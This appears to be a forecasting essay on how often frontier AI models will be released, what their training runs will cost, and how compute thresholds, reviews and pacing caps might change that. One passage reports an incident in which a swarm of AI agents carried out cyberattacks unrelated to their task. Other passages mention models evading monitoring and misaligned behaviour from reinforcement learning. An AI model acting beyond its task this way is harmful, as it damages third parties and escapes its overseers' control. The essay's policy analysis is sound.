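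The shared name "Gemini 4" doesn't establish whether two models have the same base. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Gemini 4 Argon, which preceded it by a few weeks at most. That gain is two or three times as large as the large steps in Tunguz's count. Carbon may be a larger model than Argon, in which case their bases would differ. Carbon took first place while only selected users had access, so a rule that excludes limited previews would have missed the record when it was set.

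### Models that developers haven't released

The loss charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published include four unreleased models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, which a count of public releases would have missed. Two of Anthropic's three existed before it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

A developer may keep a model private because it is still being trained or tested, is too expensive to serve, or is meant only to train smaller ones. Some private models may be early versions of later products, so adding every internal model to the public count could count the same model twice.

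The delay between training and release has varied widely. In Thompson's timeline, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. GPT-5.5 finished in March 2026 and came out in April. OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra to solve open mathematical problems by 1 August, about a month before the public launch. Thompson estimates that Astra's pretraining ended around July and that its reinforcement learning resumed on 28 August, after a two-week pause and six days before release.

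When the delay between finishing a model and releasing it shrinks, development looks faster than it is. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days for three years, while its delay falls from 210 days to 30. It finishes about 18 models but releases about 21, because some were finished before the period began. The average gap between releases is therefore 52 days, and it returns to 60 once the delay stops shrinking. Outsiders could likewise mistake a growing delay for a slowdown in research.

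Models can also affect progress while they are still internal. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6, the average researcher used more than twice the highest daily number of output tokens recorded for GPT-5.5. If an unreleased model helps build its successor, using its public release date puts the start of that help too late.

Forecasters can't rely on getting this information regularly. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Charts plotted by date also leave out each model's cost. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

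### Which count to forecast

The best count depends on the decision it is meant to inform. The levels below are approximate starting points for 2026.

| Purpose | What to count | Level in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for product changes | Launches per developer, with same-day families counted once | About 10 for OpenAI | Changes with naming and launch schedules |
| Estimating training budgets | New base models per developer | 2 to 4 for OpenAI | Mostly inferred, and misses large reinforcement-learning runs |
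| Following public capability | Records by a minimum margin on a named index | 3 or 4 a year across the industry | Depends on the index and the margin |
| Overseeing the most capable systems | Finished models, including internal ones | Unknown | Requires disclosure by developers |

For the 2030s, the number of new base models per developer is the best of these measures for linking release rates to costs, because each new base model requires paying for a pretraining run. The forecast should list confirmed and inferred base models in separate columns, so that a later disclosure can correct one without changing the other. Epoch AI's public database, which covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models since 1950, can provide a longer history. Most of those models were never near the frontier, so a forecaster has to filter them first, for example by training compute.

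The gap between releases across the whole industry is useful mainly to people who must respond to every release, such as independent testers. They should report each developer's gap alongside the industry-wide one.

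## Projecting the release rate

Forecasts of how many models will be released, and not just when, start from estimates of how much compute developers will have and how they will divide it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is the main published forecast of this kind and covers the years to 2028.

### From total compute to a count of models

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow 4.1× a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training at first and 30 per cent later. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, with an assumed share for the largest run, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold.

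Suppose, for example, that developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in one year, and the largest run uses 20 per cent of it, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Other models within a factor of ten of that run use 60 per cent and average 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so there are 12 of them. Smaller models use the rest. Counting the largest, 13 models therefore reach a fixed threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The next year, all the compute figures are 4.1 times larger. There are still 13 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, but some smaller models now exceed the fixed threshold too. If half the compute for smaller models goes to ones that average 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10 more models exceed the threshold, bringing the year's total to 23.

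Kumar and Manning expect a cumulative total of 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26, both with 90 per cent confidence. They expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay at 14 to 16 a year, largely because they assume that compute will keep roughly the same distribution across models. If one developer's runs became much larger than everyone else's, fewer models would be within that range, even while total compute grew.

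Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead of the total. Its median projection is 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It also projects 11 models a year near the frontier in 2030, with a range of 3 to 56. In tests on past data, the method missed the 2024 model counts by an average of 5 when using data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when using data up to 2019. These errors are large for a quantity that may be only 11 a year.

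### How the forecasts look in late 2026

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. The 33 models average about 14 a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. From mid-2025, developers would have to release an average of 20 a year to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028, and 78 a year to reach the top. Reaching the lower half of the range would therefore take only moderate growth.

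Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP look too high. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 by the start of 2027, but its list had only two models estimated above that level, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed 10^26 FLOP, so other developers would have to supply most of the 30.

Leading models may have used roughly 10^27 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave that estimate a few days before Anthropic's disclosure, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But outsiders often infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that Epoch AI found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It tends to overestimate the compute of developers with unusually good algorithms. The conservative scenario's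 projection of 10 models by the start of 2027 seems closer to the truth than 30.

The total number of notable models may also be growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Its median projection is growth of 18 per cent a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. These counts are weak evidence of a decline, because Epoch AI, which supplies the data, keeps adding older models as they gain citations. Stanford's count also seems to include variants that Epoch AI's forecast would merge, since Epoch AI had only 70 notable base models for 2023.

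### Cheaper models and fixed thresholds

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which models need extra oversight, so the number of models above a threshold matters to them. Growth in compute pushes more models over a fixed threshold every year, while better algorithms let capable models stay under it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. Sacks objects that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers.

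Lowering a compute threshold by a factor of ten doesn't help for long if the aim is to catch models at a fixed level of capability. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, and in 1.3 years if they improve 6× a year.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the number of models manageable but has a similar weakness. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of one tenth of that, 10^26 FLOP, excludes most of the 2026 Claude models, even some that advanced the frontier.

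### What one developer can afford

The industry forecasts don't give a rate for any one developer. A simple capacity model does:

new base models per year = yearly R&D compute budget × share spent on final runs ÷ cost per run

A developer with a compute bill of $40 billion a year, about Anthropic's current rate, could afford about 14 final training runs a year at $140 million each. This assumes that half of the bill goes to R&D, as at OpenAI in 2025, and that final runs take a tenth of R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, for a total of $2 billion.

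Both shares are assumptions for 2026. Using Anthropic's 2025 R&D share of about 60 per cent would raise the result to 17. The one-tenth share is much less certain, and using the 22.6 per cent that Denain and Wu found at MiniMax instead would raise the original result to 32.

Fourteen is far more than the two to four new base models OpenAI probably released in 2026. The cost per run could explain most of the difference. The central estimate for the year's most expensive run is $500 million, and $2 billion pays for only four runs at that price. Developers also train models of different sizes. A developer could spend the same $2 billion on one run at $800 million, two at $300 million and six at $100 million, and customers might regard only the three most expensive as new frontier models. Some of the money also has to pay for further training of existing base models.

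The change in the rate over time depends on a ratio of growth factors:

growth in new models = growth in R&D budget × growth in final-run share ÷ growth in cost per run

The table starts from 14 runs in 2026. It assumes that R&D budgets grow 1.5× a year, as in the central case for inference spending above, and that final runs continue to account for a tenth of those budgets.

| Growth in cost per run | Yearly change in the number of runs | Affordable runs in 2030 |
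|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Up 25 per cent | 35 |
| 1.5× | None | 14 |
| 2.4× | Down 38 per cent | 2 |

The last row shows a serious problem for a developer that wants to keep setting records for size. If the cost of a $500 million run grows 2.4× a year, it reaches about $17 billion in 2030. The developer's R&D budget is then about $100 billion, and a tenth of that pays for 0.6 runs a year, or one every 20 months. To release more often at that size, the developer has to move money from experiments to final runs. Half the R&D budget would pay for three runs a year. The developer could also let its largest runs grow more slowly, which seems at least as likely given what Anthropic achieved with 10^26 FLOP.

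The pressure should ease once supply limits the size of training runs. If the cost of a run then grows only 1 to 23 per cent a year, as calculated earlier, fairly modest budget growth would be enough to keep the release rate steady for the rest of the 2030s.

### Time in the pipeline

Even a developer with enough money is limited by how long training takes. The same chips can do about 3.6 consecutive 100-day runs a year, but only four nine-month runs in three years. Nine months is Epoch AI's upper estimate for the longest runs after 2030. This limit matters mainly for runs that need a developer's whole training cluster. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time.

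Reinforcement learning and testing follow pretraining. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Mythos's training ended, assuming it ended in mid-February. Such a delay postpones each release but doesn't necessarily lower the release rate. If pretraining takes four months, reinforcement learning three and testing two, each model takes nine months. But if the stages use separate chips and staff, a new model can still come out every four months.

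The slowest stage of development limits the release rate. If reinforcement learning grew to six months and the developer could put only one model through it at a time, the rate would fall from three models a year to two, no matter how fast pretraining became. A long government review could have the same effect.

New chips also affect when models are released. Epoch AI found that, across four generations of Nvidia chips, models trained on a new chip were published an average of ten months after the chip arrived. A developer that starts its biggest run shortly before a new generation arrives gets less for its money, so large base models may come in clusters, with mostly updates between clusters.

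### Serving a new model and getting customers to switch

A chip shortage might delay the release of a finished model while work on its successor continues. At launch, a new model needs enough chips for everyone who wants to try it. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said that even consumers switch immediately when a new Opus appears, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning* reports that the company holds daily meetings to divide compute among its uses. Rao also described a minimum amount of compute for model development that Anthropic won't go below, even if customers get worse service.

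Keeping many models on sale is also inefficient, since serving costs less per user when many people share the same model. An old model with few remaining users leaves some of its hardware idle. Developers that release more often therefore have to retire models sooner or charge more for the old ones.

Businesses are slower to switch than consumers because they have to check that a new model works with their own software and instructions. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model and each check costs $20,000. Checking every release would cost $240,000 a year if releases were monthly and $80,000 if they were quarterly. Unless each release brings a large improvement, the company will skip most of them. AI agents could make these checks much cheaper, in which case companies would skip fewer releases.

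### What could raise or lower the rate

Competition is the strongest reason to expect frequent releases. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on their set of benchmarks 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 was released, and that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The equivalent delay in the previous era of reasoning models was 8.5 months. A developer that released one model a year would spend more than half the year selling a model that cheaper rivals had matched. But it doesn't need a new base model for each release. Further training of an old one can be enough, as the three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss show.

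Automated engineering will probably shorten the time between releases less than some figures suggest. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, and a typical engineer merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a speed-up of 1.6× for engineering but only 1.15× to 1.2× for AI progress overall, because experiments and training also need compute. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was higher, but the same reasoning applies to release dates. If engineering takes 30 per cent of the time between two models, making it 1.6 times faster shortens the gap by 11 per cent, and even instant engineering would shorten it by only 30 per cent.

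Costlier training runs push the release rate down, partly by reducing the number of developers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned that rising training costs might leave an oligopoly at the frontier. Model production is already fairly concentrated, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba making 42 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. If two of five leading developers dropped out, the industry's total releases could fall by 40 per cent even if the other three kept up their pace. The fall would be smaller if those three took over the customers and chips of the two that left.

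For the 2030s, three new base models a year per leading developer seems a reasonable central assumption, with an 80 per cent range of one to six. Five such developers would release 15 a year, in line with Kumar and Manning's figure for models with training compute near that of the largest run. The two estimates rest on different data, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither has been tested on a decade in which compute growth slows sharply. Launches, including updates, could easily be three or four times as frequent as new base models.

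### Why one release a day is a bad forecast

Some trends in release counts, if extended, reach one new model a day by the early 2030s. Keenable's yearly count of releases quadrupled from 21 in 2023 to 84 in 2025. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass 365 in early 2028. Cloutier and colleagues report that the average gap between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 213 days to 120 and then to 51 over three successive eras. If the gap kept halving at roughly that pace, it would reach one day in about 2033.

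The first of these trends has already ended. Doubling would have meant 168 releases in 2026, but Keenable's count to the end of July implies about 94 for the year. New companies also can't keep entering the count as fast as they did.

Daily releases couldn't all be meaningful advances. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, each release would add about 0.04 points on average. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1's score is 2.8 points wide, which is about ten weeks of progress at that rate. Daily releases couldn't all be large new base models either. If the cost of a training run grows 2.4× a year, from $140 million today to $4.6 billion in 2030, 365 runs would cost $1.7 trillion a year. Developers could ship a small update every day, as many software companies do, but forecasters would learn almost nothing about training budgets from counting those updates.

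### If models never stop training

At that point, it may make more sense to treat a model as continuously changing. A developer could keep training one model and replace the version customers use every week, or whenever tests show an improvement. OpenAI has already done some of this by updating GPT-4o several times under the same name. Businesses that need predictable behaviour and anyone testing for safety will still want fixed versions. A major change in design or size would still require a new pretraining run, but those runs might be years apart. The number of named releases would then be mostly a marketing decision.

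Forecasters could instead count how often a model has changed enough to be treated as new. European guidelines cited by Epoch AI offer one rule, under which a modified model is distinct if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If each distinct model becomes the reference for the next, then:

equivalent new models per year = log (yearly growth in the model's cumulative compute) ÷ log (4/3)

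A model whose cumulative compute grows 5× a year would count as 5.6 new models per year. At 2× growth it would count as 2.4, and at 1.5×, a plausible rate for the 2030s, it would count as 1.4.

The rule can miss large gains in capability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent, although the additional training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. A count based on capability, such as one new model for every three-point rise in a developer's ECI score, would have recorded that gain, and it would still work if developers stopped naming their models.

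## Allowing for government review and agreed limits

The projections so far assume that developers alone decide when to train and release a model. That matched the record until 2026, so past trends in cost and release rate reflect almost no effect of government action. Extending those trends into the 2030s assumes that governments will not intervene, but in the United States they have already begun to.

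### Government intervention in 2026

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

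These interruptions were short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. GPT-5.6 Sol took 13 days to go from announcement to general availability, compared with an average of 57 days between OpenAI's top versions. Outsiders cannot tell whether those delays are typical. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

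Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, proposed a narrower blocking power, under which the government could stop a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According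 to The Next Web, safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

Other measures reach beyond US developers. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will pursue it through its 2027 G20 presidency. The proposed compact sets no limit on training or releases, so it would help forecasters mainly through its disclosures.

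### Delay and reviewing capacity

A fixed review period delays each release but does not make releases less frequent. If a developer finishes a model every 60 days and each model then waits 30 days for review, models finished on days 0, 60 and 120 come out on days 30, 90 and 150, still 60 days apart. The only longer gap is the 90 days between the last release before the policy starts and the first release after it. That gap is shorter if the government reviews the model while the developer is still running its own tests.

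The yearly number falls only if reviewers can't keep up:

reviews per year = models reviewed at once × 365 ÷ days per review

An office that reviews two models at a time, taking 30 days for each, can review about 24 a year. Whether that is enough depends on what needs a review. The table uses the earlier central assumption of 15 new base models a year from five developers, and assumes three or four times as many launches.

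| What needs a review | Models finished per year | Models released per year | Backlog after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base models only | 15 | 15 | None |
| Every launch, low estimate | 45 | 24 | About 60 |
| Every launch, high estimate | 60 | 24 | About 110 |

Developers would adapt long before the backlog reached 60, by merging small updates into larger ones or not releasing minor versions. The number of releases would fall sharply, but the number of new base models might not change.

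Longer reviews also reduce the number of models an office can handle. If each review took 90 days instead of 30, the same office could handle only eight models a year, too few even for the new base models. If reviews become three times longer, a forecaster should therefore check whether the office's staff has tripled too.

Delay still has a commercial cost. If a US developer has to wait 30 days and its foreign rival doesn't, a 4.8-month lead, like the one Claude Opus 4.5 had over Kimi K2.6, shrinks by about a fifth. The developer then has less time to charge a premium for the model and less reason to spend heavily on training it. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the model for its own research during the review, since the review would not delay work on its next model.

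### Licences, thresholds and chip controls

Under a licensing system, the regulator can refuse a model, so the release rate depends on the approval rate as well as on capacity. If each application cost $20 million in testing, legal work and staff time, it would add 4 per cent to the cost of a $500 million training run but double the cost of a $20 million one. Licensing would therefore add little to the cost of the largest runs, but it could reduce the number of companies that attempt smaller ones.

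A compute threshold determines which developers have to meet the other requirements. It doesn't slow anyone by itself, but it gives developers near the line a reason to stop training just below it. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December, adds a spending test. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's strictest rules would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier AI research in the past twelve months. Better algorithms can bring a training run under the FLOP threshold, but a company would still be over the spending threshold unless it cut its research budget.

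Chip controls limit the supply of compute. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Each training run would probably cost more too, because Moonshot would have to use scarcer or less efficient chips. US developers might benefit if cheap open models took longer to catch up, because they could charge a premium for each of their own models for longer and would be under less pressure to replace it.

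### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, pacing can succeed without reducing the number of models developers release.

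Amodei took up the idea in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since the summer. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
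2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research, but he does not want to halt training. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

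Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay, but agreeing on details has been harder. Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how difficult pacing is.

### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most specific proposal from inside a company. He expects further transformative capabilities when pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. He proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further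 limits would follow the first.

Comparing companies requires a correction, because loss per token depends on how a model divides text. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out, and each shorter token is easier to predict. The correction itself is simple:

loss per word = loss per token × tokens per word

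For example, a model with a loss of 0.70 per token and 1.3 tokens per word has a loss of 0.91 per word. A model with a lower loss of 0.65 per token but 1.6 tokens per word has a higher loss per word, at 1.04. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for tokens per word would not be hard.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to using loss as a limit, summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Second, a developer could change its training to make loss look worse without making the model worse, at almost no cost. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic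 has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but they are harder to turn into a single limit that developers must not exceed.

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the second objection with the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick, though perhaps not a subtle one. They still favour a loss limit as a start, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

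The unused improvements that build up under a limit matter most for a cost forecast. If algorithms improve 3× a year and chips 1.49×, a $500 million run at the limit would cost about $25 million to repeat two years later. Final runs could become much cheaper while the limit held, as developers spent their money on experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead. When the limit rose, a $500 million run could immediately use 20 times as much effective compute as the original. A trend line fitted to the years under the limit would miss that jump.

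### A cap on research compute

Another approach is to limit the compute used to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little without stronger measures afterwards.

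In the earlier capacity model, a developer with a $40 billion compute bill could afford 14 final runs a year. If a cap cut its R&D from half of that bill to 15 per cent, and a tenth of R&D still went to final runs, it could afford only four. To keep all 14, the developer would have to spend a third of its R&D budget on final runs and give up many of its experiments, which would slow its algorithmic progress. The calculation treats all R&D as capabilities research, so it somewhat overstates the cut.

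A cap on research's share of compute is also weaker when total compute grows quickly. Cutting that share from 50 to 15 per cent reduces research spending 3.3-fold. Spending then returns to its old level in about two years if the compute bill grows 1.7× to 2× a year, or in four years if it grows 1.35× a year. The same cap would therefore restrain developers for longer if it started in the 2030s, once growth in total compute had slowed.

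The hardest part of setting a limit is deciding which activities it covers. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition: restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress, companies must not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything a company does would pass all three tests, but it would also restrict safety research and service to customers. Westover and Sheffield exempt some of that work and accept that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, a study of how models follow instructions could make them both safer and more useful. They would rather count harmless activities by mistake than miss important ones.

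A deployment lag avoids part of this problem by restricting which models researchers may use. Under a six-month lag, a company could do AI research only with models that are at least six months old, or no more capable than those. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two because a cap works immediately and a lag lasts longer. SB 27 would combine them from April 2027 if it passes. Its lag would still let developers sell a new model to customers, so it would slow research without directly reducing the number of releases. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing a lag also requires disclosure, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

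### The case against limits

The US administration's main objection is competition with China. In early November, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The September accord reflected the same view. Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

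The competition argument is strongest against a limit that binds only US companies. Supporters of such a limit reply that it would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker US models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. That is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would fade as they caught up.

Other critics question who would control the pace or how pacing would work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the leading company proposes it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a full pause a blunder because progress might resume later in worse conditions. He finds pacing more promising but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. He still expects governments to try it soon, and fears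 they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Assigning probabilities to the branches

Extrapolating trends can't show how likely such limits are, so a forecaster should define a few distinct scenarios, give each a probability, and forecast cost and release rate separately within each. The scenarios below describe the strictest rule that binds the largest US developers for at least two years of the 2030s. The probabilities and effects are judgements.

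| Strictest rule | Probability | New base models per leading developer per year | Cost of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments or review | 40% | 3 | Follows the other limits |
| Mandatory review or licensing | 35% | 2.5 to 3 | Little changed |
| National cap on capability or research compute | 20% | 1 to 2 | Grows more slowly, then may jump |
| International cap that includes China | 5% | 0 to 1 | Falls while the cap holds |

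The main reason to give some kind of cap a one-in-four chance is its unusually broad support. Leading developers' chief executives have endorsed pacing, and a state bill would require it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of US adults said AI is developing too fast. However, the Trump administration opposes strong regulation, companies haven't agreed on a measure, and no cap has yet taken effect anywhere. The administration's opposition is weak evidence about the 2030s, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and later presidents may decide differently.

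The weighted average, using the midpoint of each range, is 2.5 new base models a year, compared with 3 without binding limits. The average is less useful than the individual branches, because a planner who prepares for 2.5 will be badly wrong if a cap holds the number at one.

The probabilities should also depend on how fast AI is advancing. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that AI research accelerates sharply, and that governments impose a cap in half of those cases but in only one in eight of the others. The overall chance of a cap is still 25 per cent, but two thirds of that chance comes from the fast cases. Subtracting the same average effect from every forecast would leave the highest projections too high and the lowest too low.

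## Combining the parts into scenarios for 2030 to 2039

The branches above vary only what governments do. A full forecast also has to account for chips, money and algorithms, which affect one another. Few published projections reach the 2030s, and most of those predict AI's abilities or the world's supply of chips, not the cost of a model.

### Published long-range projections

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has the broadest scope. It simulates AI and the world economy together. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which determines the share of human work that AI can do, and that work adds to economic output. Part of the output goes back into AI, so gains in one year raise investment in the next.

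In GATE, an imaginary planner sets investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this to avoid guessing how AI markets will work, but a planner can't go bankrupt or run out of willing lenders. GATE is therefore better at showing how much AI spending would be worthwhile than how much companies will manage to spend. Users can make the planner unsure what extra compute will achieve, which should reduce investment. The model leaves out shortages of training data.

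*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) models when AI will automate coding and then AI research. It extrapolates METR's time horizons, allows for growth in compute and staff to slow, accounts for AI's contribution to research, and runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn settings. Only some of the settings are based on data. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, got a median of late 2030 for full coding automation, then moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. His 80 per cent range is 2027 to 2085. The same post reports that GATE, with its median settings, predicts human-level AI in 2034.

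Neither model forecasts the price of a training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) forecasts this price in 2023 dollars by extending cost trends and companies' investment plans. The AI model names below are only labels for size.

| Generation | Expected | Final run | Cost of the run | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | $100 million to $1 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion |
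| GPT-6 | 2028 | 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP | $1 billion to $10 billion | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| GPT-7 | 2030 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | $10 billion to $100 billion | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | After 2030 | 9 × 10^29 FLOP | $100 billion to $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

The main assumption is that costs rise tenfold with each generation. This looks wrong for the last step, where compute rises only 4.5-fold. Each FLOP would have to become more expensive, unless the earlier cost is at the top of its range and the later cost is at the bottom.

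*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the growth of computing power from chip production. Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027, and the forecast stops at that date. Until then, he expects chips to improve 1.35× a year and the number made to grow 1.65× a year, so the world's computing power grows about 2.25× a year. The leading developer's share of that power also grows 1.5× a year. After 2027, Dean expects a shortage of wafers to cut growth in the number of chips to 1.25× a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, new computing capacity would grow about 1.7× a year, within the range of 1.5× to 1.8× calculated earlier.

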